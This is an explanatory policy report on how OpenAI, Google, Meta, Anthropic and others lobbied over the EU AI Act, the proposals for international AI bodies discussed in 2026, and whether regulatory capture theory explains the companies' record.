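In the United States, OpenAI, Google and Meta have argued that one rule for a whole market is better than many. The EU has had such a rule, the AI Act, since 2024. The Act rests on Article 114 of the EU's treaties, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the Parliament's in-house research office. That article lets the EU replace differing national laws so that companies can sell across the EU on the same terms. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta have all asked the EU to lighten the Act, though a developer that mainly wants uniformity should find a good deal to like in it.

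### What companies asked for while the EU wrote the AI Act

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Its draft sorted AI systems by use. Software for screening job applicants or grading exams would count as "high-risk" and have to meet strict requirements for transparency and human oversight. General-purpose models fit this scheme badly, because customers can use the same model to write poems or to rank job applicants. Some legislators wanted to treat such models as high-risk by default.

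OpenAI lobbied against that idea in private, as Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, showed with records he obtained from the Commission. Three OpenAI employees first met Commission officials in June 2022. An official who knew about the meeting said that OpenAI seemed afraid of overregulation but did not explain what good regulation would look like. In September the company sent a seven-page paper with more specific requests:

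- Drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. OpenAI thought a duty to label AI content would be enough.
- Don't count modest uses in hiring and education as high-risk, such as drafting exam questions for a teacher to review.
- Let developers update a system quickly for safety reasons without waiting for a long official assessment.

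The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and exempted systems that only help people make decisions. It put "foundation models", meaning powerful models trained on large amounts of data, in a separate category with fewer duties, such as assessing risks and disclosing copyrighted training material. OpenAI told Perrigo that it supported this category.

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, concluded that OpenAI "got what they asked for". But Microsoft and Google had asked for much the same thing, so the records are better evidence of what OpenAI wanted than of its influence.

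In May 2023, about a week after asking the US Senate for a licensing agency, Altman told reporters in London that he had "a lot" of criticisms of the AI Act and that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave. Vogel and Kagan argued that companies comply with strict rules if leaving the market would cost more, and Europe is the kind of market they had in mind.

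OpenAI's positions in Washington and Brussels are more consistent than they look. Altman wanted licenses for future systems, not for 2023 models, and OpenAI asked the EU not to put its existing models in the strictest category. Neither position would have added much to the cost of the products OpenAI was already selling. But the European law was close to passing, while Congress had no licensing bill.

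By the end of 2023, the most serious resistance to rules for AI models came from European governments. Mistral, a months-old Paris start-up advised by former French digital minister Cédric O, argued that the EU should regulate products built on AI models, not the models themselves. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, instead of binding rules. Germany also had its own model developer, Aleph Alpha.

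The Parliament refused, and negotiators reached a compromise in December. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The compromise kept the governments' codes, but as a way to comply with binding rules.

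### The Code of Practice

The first of these codes, which independent experts wrote for the Commission, came out on July 10, 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to developers of the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still show that they comply with the Act in some other way, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

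The table compares each company's decision on signing the Code with the position it took in the United States that summer, when the Senate removed the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The decisions come from the European Commission's list of signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

| Company | Decision on the code | Stated reason | Position at home, June to August 2025 |
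|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed in full | A workable way to meet EU rules and grow in Europe | Leaned toward the moratorium, then asked California to accept the code as compliance |
| Anthropic | Signed in full | The code promotes transparency and safety | Opposed the moratorium and proposed a federal transparency law |
| Google | Signed in full | Hoped it would give Europeans access to good AI tools, but feared it would slow development | Backed the moratorium through lobbyists |
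| Microsoft | Signed in full | Wanted to be supportive, and welcomed direct talks with the EU's AI Office | Backed the moratorium through lobbyists |
| xAI | Signed only the safety chapter | Thought the other parts would hurt innovation and the copyright rules went too far | Took no clear side |
| Meta | Refused | Legal uncertainty, and demands beyond those of the Act | Backed the moratorium through lobbyists |

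Google and Microsoft accepted detailed duties in Europe in the same weeks that their lobbyists reportedly wanted to stop American states from enforcing milder ones. These positions are consistent, because the AI Act already bound both companies in Europe and the code made it easier to follow, while in the United States they still had a chance to avoid the rules altogether. Signing the code is therefore weak evidence that a company approves of its requirements.

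Meta's refusal to sign the EU's AI code is more informative, because refusing meant extra work. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Bloomberg's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). He also said Meta shared the concerns of European businesses that had criticized the rules. But in May 2024 Meta had joined xAI, OpenAI and others in signing the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which developers promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. CSIS counts those commitments among the lightest of the nine frameworks it compared, and no regulator enforces them.

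Mistral and other European companies asked for a two-year delay to the Act, and soon afterward Mistral signed the code in full. The Commission rejected the request, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Companies soon had another chance to ask for a delay.

### The simplification package

In the autumn of 2025 the Commission asked for evidence on how to simplify the EU's digital laws. Meta's *Call for Evidence* (2025), a submission dated October 14, is the most radical request by a leading American developer. Meta wanted the EU to pause the whole AI Act and remove its rules on general-purpose models. It made several arguments against those rules:

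- Computing power is a poor measure of danger. A huge translation model might be harmless, while a smaller one trained to manipulate people could do real damage.
- Developers can't measure training computation exactly. The AI Office's own guidelines allow a 30% margin of error.
- The Act requires companies to follow standard testing methods that don't exist yet.
- Developers face one set of duties for a model and another for the products built on it.

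The first argument is the strongest, and Newsom made a similar one when he vetoed SB 1047. The second is weaker because a threshold can work with a 30% margin if most models are well above or below it. Meta also wrote that the risks behind the rules had "not materialised". Six months later, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, which had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities. CSIS notes that Mythos led even the Trump administration to consider reviewing models before release.

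Meta also complained of a "patchwork of national rules" in Europe, by which it meant how the rules are enforced. Each member state appoints its own authorities, and some had named more than ten. Meta wanted one enforcement system and a single point of contact. It was content for the EU to set a uniform rule, but wanted that rule to demand much less.

OpenAI made a milder request in 2025, urging the EU to simplify its AI rules and align them with its plans for data centers and AI skills, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls on EU to Review, Simplify AI Rules*.

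The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the proposal (Euronews, 2025). Its European branch, CCIA Europe, then asked for more realistic deadlines in its *Position Paper on the European Commission's Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The main high-risk rules were due to apply on August 2, 2026, so legislators had to agree on a delay before then. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), another trade association, complained that this left no time to resolve the harder questions, and asked legislators to pass the delay separately. Legislators kept the delay and the harder questions in one law. It took effect on July 27, six days before the deadline, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

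| Rule | New starting date |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and border control | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into products such as lifts and toys | August 2, 2028 |
| Watermarks on AI-generated content | December 2, 2026, two months earlier than the Commission had proposed |

These dates come from SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the law also bans more kinds of AI and gives the AI Office a larger role in enforcement. That larger role is a step toward the single system Meta wanted.

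Meta did not get its main request. The delays mostly help companies that sell or use AI for sensitive decisions, and the rules on general-purpose models stayed in the Act. The Commission was due to gain the power to enforce those rules on August 2, 2026, including by demanding access to a model or ordering its recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Meta may get another chance, because the Commission is also reviewing the combined effect of all its digital laws.

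### From an atomic energy agency to a US-led coalition

In May 2023, while OpenAI was criticizing the European law, it was also asking for a global regulator. In a short essay called *Governance of Superintelligence*, Altman and two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The new authority would cover only projects above some level of ability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies release a model. The founders wanted it to focus on risks to human survival and leave other questions, such as what an AI system may say, to individual countries. They did not say who would run it.

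The IAEA's inspectors can enter a country's nuclear sites because its government has signed an agreement that lets them in. The agency can't punish anybody, but it can report a country to the UN Security Council. An AI agency with similar powers would therefore need a treaty among governments, including ones that distrust each other. The Supremacy Clause covers treaties as well as federal statutes, so such a treaty could also override state laws if the Senate ratified it, a possibility OpenAI's founders did not discuss.

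OpenAI's later proposals were for a narrower group of countries. In July 2024 Altman called for a coalition led by the United States to keep ahead of authoritarian governments, particularly China's. His plan had four parts, starting with security (Fortune, 2024). He also told Axios that both Washington and state governments needed to act with more urgency (*Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*, 2024). Four weeks later OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, partly because a state would enforce it. In his call for state action, Altman may have been thinking more of data centers and power plants than of safety laws, since OpenAI's letter left that infrastructure to the states.

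The IAEA comparison came up again in February 2026, at an AI summit in India. Altman said the world may need "something like an IAEA" that could respond quickly to changing circumstances, according to Outlook India's *Altman Calls For Global AI Regulator* (2026).

### The G7 lunch

On June 17, 2026, the heads of several AI companies had lunch with the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, in Évian-les-Bains, France. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, attended, as did Alexandr Wang of Meta and leaders from outside the G7.

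The export controls on two Anthropic models, five days earlier, had shown other governments that Washington could take away AI systems their companies and agencies relied on. Lehane told reporters that common safety standards could help ensure "ongoing and continued access" to the most advanced models, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). He described a US-led forum for democratic countries.

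Altman wanted an international forum to set accepted testing standards and analyze risks impartially. Amodei wanted a US-led coalition to cooperate on access to models, a chip trade that excludes China, and threats such as bioterrorism. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* attributes Amodei's requests to people who knew about the discussions, so these requests are less certain than his published ones. Hassabis called for a "U.S.-led standards body" that would work with other democracies.

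Altman also told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." OpenAI released excerpts from his remarks, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026).

According to an OpenAI official cited in Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026), Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared Altman's forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he used to chair. That board, which governments created after the 2008 financial crisis, makes recommendations that national regulators can turn into law. The lunch produced no commitments. The same day, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for a global AI organization open to all countries, according to Quartz (2026).

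### Altman's forum and Hassabis's standards body

Altman described his proposed forum in a Financial Times article on July 1. It would make AI technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). He named aviation safety rules, financial standards and the IAEA as models, and argued that rivals had governed dangerous technologies together even during the Cold War. That argument is hard to reconcile with a forum for democracies, since the IAEA was useful largely because it included the Soviet Union.

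Hassabis published a fuller plan on July 14, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wanted the United States to create a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that supervises American brokers under federal oversight. AI companies would probably provide most of the money. The process would work roughly as follows:

1. The body chooses a set of tests and updates them regularly. Any model that scores high enough counts as a frontier model, wherever it was built and whether or not its weights are open.
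2. Developers voluntarily share these models with the body up to 30 days before release. Together with federal agencies and national laboratories, it tests them for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological threats and deception.
3. Once the tests prove reliable, developers have to pass them before releasing a frontier model in the United States.
4. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

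Defining a frontier model by test scores avoids the objection that Meta and others make to computing thresholds. It would include a capable model trained with little computing power and leave out a large one with limited abilities. But once high scores bring duties, developers have a reason to score badly on purpose. Hassabis expects the "Frontier Lab" label to carry prestige, which might weaken that incentive.

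SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026) cites an Axios report that Hassabis had discussed the plan with the White House, European officials and rival companies, and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year. A week later, Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) reported that support for the plan was growing.

ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* points out that it is unclear why foreign companies would submit to American approval. The only pressure on them would be the threat of losing American customers. That threat could work on a company that sells subscriptions, but a Chinese developer that gives away its model weights could post them on a foreign website, and Americans could still download them.

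| Proposal | Who would sit on the body | What it could compel | Whose laws would yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's founders, May 2023 | Not stated | Inspections, audits and limits on release, above a threshold | Countries would keep other subjects; US states not mentioned |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Countries in a US-led coalition | Not stated | Not stated |
| Altman, July 2026 | Governments, independent experts and others, led by the United States | Not stated, but those who break the rules could lose access to the technology | Not stated |
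| Hassabis, July 2026 | A board that includes independent experts and open-source representatives, under federal oversight | Nothing at first; later, a test that models must pass before release in the United States | Not stated |

None of the 2026 proposals settles what would happen to state laws or the EU's AI Act. The FINRA comparison suggests that state laws could survive, since state regulators still license brokers and prosecute fraud alongside FINRA. OpenAI has gone further than the others in describing how the levels of government would connect. In his July essay, Lehane added a global stage to reverse federalism. Once Congress had adopted the states' matching laws, the United States would use that national standard to lead an international one. A stricter law in one state would disrupt the first step of this plan, which depends on the states' laws matching.

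### Binding rules or recognition of each other's tests

Companies that ask for "global standards" may want binding rules that let an international body stop a company from doing something. Or they may want mutual recognition, where each government keeps its own rules but accepts proof that a company has met another's. OpenAI asked for a form of recognition when it proposed that California treat signatories of the European code as compliant.

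Under mutual recognition, a developer could test a model once and use the results in ten countries. In the cost model from the third section, this would save a company most of the cost of differences between laws but would not reduce the cost of strict requirements. A binding global rule could cost the company more than it pays now if the rule were stricter than any national law.

The 2023 proposal was for binding rules. Hassabis' plan becomes binding at its third stage, but only in the United States, and he hopes it will later lead to shared international standards. Altman's forum is closer to mutual recognition, because its main products would be accepted standards and expert analysis. His article mentions a "governance mechanism over the labs", but the only penalty he describes is losing access to the technology, which would matter to a country that buys AI from American companies but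 much less to the companies themselves.

Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), a commentary from a Washington think tank, similarly criticizes the executives' offer at the G7. It compares their wish for common standards with the industry's complaints about differing state laws, and calls the wish legitimate. But it warns that technical standards alone could solve the companies' problem while governments only appeared to act. As an example of standards with consequences, it cites those of the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering. Countries that ignore them risk a blacklist that cuts them off from much of the financial system.

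A body with real powers would also have to check what companies were doing. SiliconANGLE notes that inspectors can visit an aircraft or a nuclear plant, but developers train models inside data centers that outsiders can barely see into. A secret training run would therefore be hard to detect. Hassabis' plan partly avoids the problem by testing finished models, but a coordinated slowdown would need a way to inspect unfinished ones.

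### The same months at home

Altman also told the leaders at the G7 lunch that "no single lab should be making the decisions", according to Axios' *New global order* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's plan for federal law, published two weeks earlier. Under the plan, developers would have to publish the results of federal testing, but they would still decide whether to release their models. In early September Altman praised the government's voluntary review of OpenAI's next model, Astra, as a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

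Anthropic has asked for much the same rules in different places. It wrote in 2025 that governments could apply its proposed transparency framework "at the federal, state, or international level", as CSIS notes. Its June 2026 plan for Congress set a threshold of 10^25 operations, the same as the EU's. But accounts of Amodei's requests at the G7 focus on chips, security and access to models, and don't mention the powers to block a release that he was asking Congress for that month. He also asked for American leadership while Anthropic was trying to get American export controls on its own models lifted.

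Hassabis's plan would eventually require developers to pass a test before releasing a model, which is stricter than anything in the Massachusetts proposal. Google opposed that proposal in September 2026, two months after he published the plan. Google might object to regulation by Massachusetts, or to visits from evaluators every few months, and still accept a strict national test. The plan also may not be Google's position, since Hassabis published it under his own name and Axios called it "a personal manifesto" in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

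OpenAI's lobbying in Germany is the closest comparison, because it falls in the same month as the company's letters to Massachusetts. Germany's lobby register, unlike the American LD-2 report, includes a description of what a company wants. In its entry of August 5, 2026, in the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), OpenAI said it wanted a "competitive" implementation of the AI Act in Germany and a German AI safety institute, to which it would contribute its experience from abroad. It reported spending between €180,001 and €190,000 on lobbying in Germany in 2025, roughly a quarter of what it spent on federal lobbying in the United States in the last three months of that year.

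Two weeks after that entry, OpenAI warned Massachusetts about "fragmented oversight". A German institute would be one more public body that might want to test the same models as its American and British counterparts. Extra tests from Berlin would create as much work for a developer as extra tests from Boston, unless the governments agreed to accept each other's results. OpenAI can still argue that national governments have more expertise, because they have intelligence agencies and classified information and Massachusetts does not.

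## Does regulatory capture explain the record?

Critics accuse AI companies of regulatory capture both when the companies ask for rules and when they ask for none. Some suspected that OpenAI wanted licenses in 2023 to shut out competitors. Others saw the 2025 campaign against state laws as an attempt to escape regulation altogether. If regulatory capture is to explain both cases, it needs a strict definition, because otherwise no evidence could count against it.

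### What counts as capture

The idea of regulatory capture comes mainly from the economist George Stigler (1971), who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Governments can coerce people in ways companies can't, and an industry can use that power to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes for its products or fix prices. Stigler expected most industries to prefer control over entry to cash, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new major airline since 1938. People now routinely credit Stigler with the idea of capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture".

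Stigler thought researchers should infer a regulation's purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject this method, because nearly every rule benefits somebody and a search for winners will always find some. They define capture as regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the industry's interest, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore:

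- offer an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong
- show that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted
- show that the industry meant to cause the change and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it

A motive does not meet this standard. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that had recently created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He expected the commission to adopt the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted his letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one person with a stake in the outcome predicted.

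They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Weak capture makes a regulation worse but still leaves the public better off than no regulation would. Strong capture does so much damage that the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or started again.

Companies can also capture policy to weaken it, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. Preemption is one of their examples. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies declared that state mortgage laws did not apply to the institutions they supervised.

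### Lobbying, raising rivals' costs, and bootleggers

Lobbying becomes regulatory capture only if it succeeds and harms the public. Companies often have information that lawmakers need, and lawmakers can reject their requests.

A company that tries to raise its rivals' costs wants higher profits, whatever happens to the public. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) showed that a large company can gain from a rule that costs it money, as long as the rule raises the price it can charge by more than it raises the company's average cost.

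As a hypothetical example, suppose a large AI developer has half the market, and a new rule adds $3 a month to its smaller competitors' cost per subscriber. Suppose also that when prices rise by 1%, customers buy 1% less and the smaller competitors supply 1% more. The large developer can then raise its monthly price by $1, a third of its competitors' extra cost, without losing sales. It gains if its own cost per subscriber rises by less than $1. If the rule exempts the smaller competitors, the price doesn't change, and the large developer loses whatever it spends on compliance.

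A rule that puts small companies at a disadvantage may still be good policy, so the disadvantage alone does not show capture. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of drug approval. Large drug companies can afford to prove that a new medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small ones, yet the requirement may still do more good than harm.

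Companies and campaigners can also want the same law for different reasons, like the "Baptists and bootleggers" in the third section. Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s and was surprised that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in removing costly rules. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) compares them to bootleggers, who sold more alcohol when Sunday closing laws shut the bars. In AI, safety groups such as Encode would be the Baptists, and a developer that profits from the laws they want would be the bootlegger. One company can also be both, if its leaders believe that AI is dangerous and expect a safety law to cost their competitors more.

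### What policy experts said in 2024

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people who worked on AI policy, including a congressional staffer, academics and think tank employees. Most were in the United States. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. In interviews lasting 40 to 60 minutes, interviewees saw a list of ways companies can influence policy, could add others, and said which mattered most.

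| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by presenting regulation as a gift to China | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, including private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Funding or otherwise influencing academic research | 10 |
| Controlling what information policymakers get | 9 |
| Social or intellectual status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

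Most of the experts interviewed worried about corrosive capture, in which companies bring about weak rules or none. Only three discussed the use of regulation to hurt competitors. One thought that barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. Another thought that AI companies weren't yet seeking protection from competitors because their products weren't yet commercially successful, a reason that no longer applies. Most of the experts did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured.

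The study is small and its sample was not random. Showing people a list of channels may have led them to mention more. The interviews took place before any state had passed a law on frontier models, so they are better evidence of how companies approach lawmakers than of what those companies have achieved.

The interviewees also named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. Showing capture requires an account of what the public interest is, and these experts would have given several different ones.

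A larger count has the same problem. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 ways of influencing regulation and counts 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common arguments were that regulation stifles innovation, creates red tape or harms the national interest. The researchers say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their count is evidence that companies try to influence policy, which is part of the evidence Carpenter and Moss ask for, but it can't show whether the attempts worked or the public lost out.

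### Do companies favor the regulator they can influence most?

A company trying to capture its regulator should want its rules made where it has the most influence. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers who know little about a technology turn to the dominant companies for expertise. The risk of capture is greater where technology changes fast and a few companies hold most of the resources. A company seeking capture would therefore find CAISI attractive as a regulator, because CAISI has tested models only with companies' consent.

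OpenAI has wanted CAISI to lead. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the company was trying, with its June 2026 plan, to give responsibility to CAISI and keep power away from the National Security Agency, an aim he agreed with. But the plan would also have made testing mandatory and given CAISI more money and staff, which a company that wanted a weak regulator would have had little reason to ask for.

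Companies might also avoid a central regulator because other groups could capture it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies among the groups that feel threatened by AI and might press a regulator to restrict it. The paper adds that large technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that keep competitors out. OpenAI's 2023 request for a licensing agency looks like an exception, though the company did not keep asking for one.

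The rules for outside evaluators deserve more suspicion. None of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that companies were seeking capture through the design of regulatory institutions, but the interviews took place before Anthropic proposed, in a draft bill, that evaluators certify themselves.

### Do the laws match what companies already do?

This prediction has the most support in the record, since CSIS found that only state bills close to industry practice became law. New York's RAISE Act lost its requirement for outside evaluation after fierce opposition, and the final version also dropped its protections for whistleblowers. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law because compliance would cost them little while their competitors had to catch up.

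Existing practice is not a high standard. CSIS cites a rating by SaferAI, a group that assesses developers' risk management, in which the best company scored 34%. A law that only requires what companies already do would hold them to roughly that level.

However, regulators also copy industry practice because it is the only practice they can observe. According to CSIS, much of the similarity between laws exists because the same academics, campaigners and companies advised on all of them. Some of those advisers wanted stricter laws than they got.

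The table applies the test from Carpenter and Moss to five decisions.

| Decision | Did policy move toward what companies wanted? | Did companies act to cause it? | Possible measure of the public interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto of California's SB 1047, 2024 | Yes | Yes, OpenAI and others opposed the bill | Disputed, since Newsom thought the bill missed dangerous small models |
| Senate vote on the ten-year moratorium, 2025 | No | Yes, several reportedly lobbied for the moratorium | Not needed, because policy didn't move |
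| Amendments to New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Yes | Probably, since OpenAI pressed for a law like California's | The version that legislators first passed |
| Colorado's rewrite of its AI law, 2026 | Yes | Yes, xAI sued | The original 2024 law |
| Illinois's SB 315, 2026 | Only partly, since the audits stayed | Yes, and some opposed the bill | The law itself |

The RAISE Act comes closest to weak capture, because the amendments weakened it in the direction OpenAI was pushing. But calling this capture means treating the first version as the measure of what the public needed. In ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Carpenter suggests using the intent of laws that have passed and survived challenge in court, and the first version never took effect. Elected officials also made the changes openly, and Carpenter and Moss think that deregulation by elected politicians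 is less likely to count as capture than deregulation by an agency.

The Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy statement on laws like Colorado's is more like their banking example, because an agency, not Congress, would declare the state laws displaced. But the commission was carrying out a presidential order, and the fact that companies welcomed the order doesn't necessarily mean they caused it.

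### Do the rules reach smaller competitors?

The laws mostly don't raise start-ups' costs, because they set revenue thresholds, such as the $500 million in California and New York. A start-up below the threshold doesn't have to publish a safety framework. In the earlier example, this would mean that its larger competitors can't charge more.

This doesn't prove that the large companies were being generous. Stigler thought small companies have more influence in politics than in the market. For example, when the federal government limited oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they used each day, while the largest could import only 3.8%. Legislators who like start-ups would probably have exempted them from AI laws whatever the large developers wanted.

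An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have been more useful against cheap competitors, because it covered models made by distillation with at least $5 million of computing. CSIS thinks legislators had the Chinese company DeepSeek in mind and dropped the clause because small, powerful models made in other ways would have escaped it.

The rules could still burden large competitors. CSIS cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that only three models had passed the 10^26 threshold by May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. If those estimates are right, Anthropic had endorsed a California law whose main duties applied to its competitors but not to itself. But Anthropic had also complained that the threshold might miss powerful models.

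In August 2026, OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53 revived the argument about small companies. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said that monitoring models during development would push costs onto "smaller upstarts" and could create a "moat" around established companies. A year earlier, OpenAI had made a similar argument against state rules when it wrote to Newsom about compliance costs: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

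Kimura's prediction depends on California extending the law to more companies. Under the existing revenue threshold, the new duties need not apply to small developers, which also weakens OpenAI's 2025 warning. Kimura sells the kind of product that such a law would make companies buy, so if anything he stands to gain from the rules he was criticizing. He also thought the protections might be necessary even if his prediction was right.

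### David Sacks's charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's leading adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described his fear of where AI was heading.

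Amodei published a reply a week later. He wrote that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so hurting them would make no sense. He also pointed out that SB 53's revenue threshold exempted small companies, and that Anthropic preferred a national standard to separate state laws.

The revenue threshold is a good answer to the claim about start-ups, at least for the law Anthropic had endorsed the month before. The claim that Anthropic caused the wave of state laws is even weaker, because states had introduced hundreds of AI bills, most of which had nothing to do with frontier models, and Anthropic had declined to support the original version of SB 1047.

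Amodei's answer leaves out the possibility that Anthropic gained an advantage over companies its own size. SB 53 mostly required what Anthropic was already doing, so it probably cost Anthropic less than it cost some competitors. This fits Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" theory better than regulatory capture, unless Sacks can also show that the public was worse off with the law than without it.

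Accusations of capture can serve private interests too. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the term for cases where industry interests allege capture to defeat a regulation. Wei and colleagues also questioned the sincerity of companies that make the accusation when it helps them, and cited Andreessen Horowitz among their examples. Sacks came from venture investing too, which is a reason to check his claim carefully but doesn't make it false.

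### Rules that would cost the company that proposes them

Capture theory can explain why a company would ask for expensive rules only if the company expects to gain more than it pays. OpenAI said its new safeguards for training and testing models had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had already begun paying for them when it asked California to require similar safeguards of others.

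Economists have attributed this pattern to self-interest before. In 1992 Kip Viscusi noted that large companies stopped seeking changes to federal limits on cotton dust once they had complied, presumably because the cost of compliance kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia or public support for the limits could also explain why the companies stopped. OpenAI's request is just as ambiguous, because the company had learned from the Hugging Face attack that unreleased models were dangerous and had also taken on costs that its competitors might not have.

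Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts proposal is harder to explain as capture. Outside evaluations every 120 days would cost a developer roughly the same whether it had one million subscribers or a hundred million, so they wouldn't raise the cost of serving each additional subscriber, the increase that drives up the price in Salop and Scheffman's basic model. The evaluations could still help Anthropic if they drove a competitor out of the market or delayed its releases. But Google is far larger than Anthropic and is unlikely to leave over the cost of three evaluations a year.

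In June 2026 Anthropic also asked Congress to consider letting the federal government block dangerous models, while the company was in disputes with that government. A company seeking a friendly regulator would have been unlikely to choose one it was in disputes with.

A company risks little by supporting a costly proposal that nobody expects to pass. OpenAI's 2023 request for licenses was such a proposal, and parts of Anthropic's federal plan could be too. Wei and colleagues noted that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Anthropic's leaked draft, which was weaker in several ways than its published plan, fits that description, but it falls short of capture because Congress never adopted it.

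The Massachusetts proposal is better evidence of what Anthropic would accept, because the state's Senate had already passed it when the company's position became news in September.

### Are calls for a slowdown a form of collusion?

By 2026 some AI executives were also publicly calling for slower development. Amodei asked the federal government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competing developers could discuss safety. Altman said safety work didn't have to wait for one. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

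The subscribers' theory makes economic sense. Competition forces developers to spend enormous sums on each new model, and they could all save money by agreeing to release models less often. Subscribers would then pay the same price for a product that improved more slowly. Salop and Scheffman note that companies protected by barriers to entry can sometimes profit even when costs rise equally for all of them, whereas an agreed slowdown would lower their costs.

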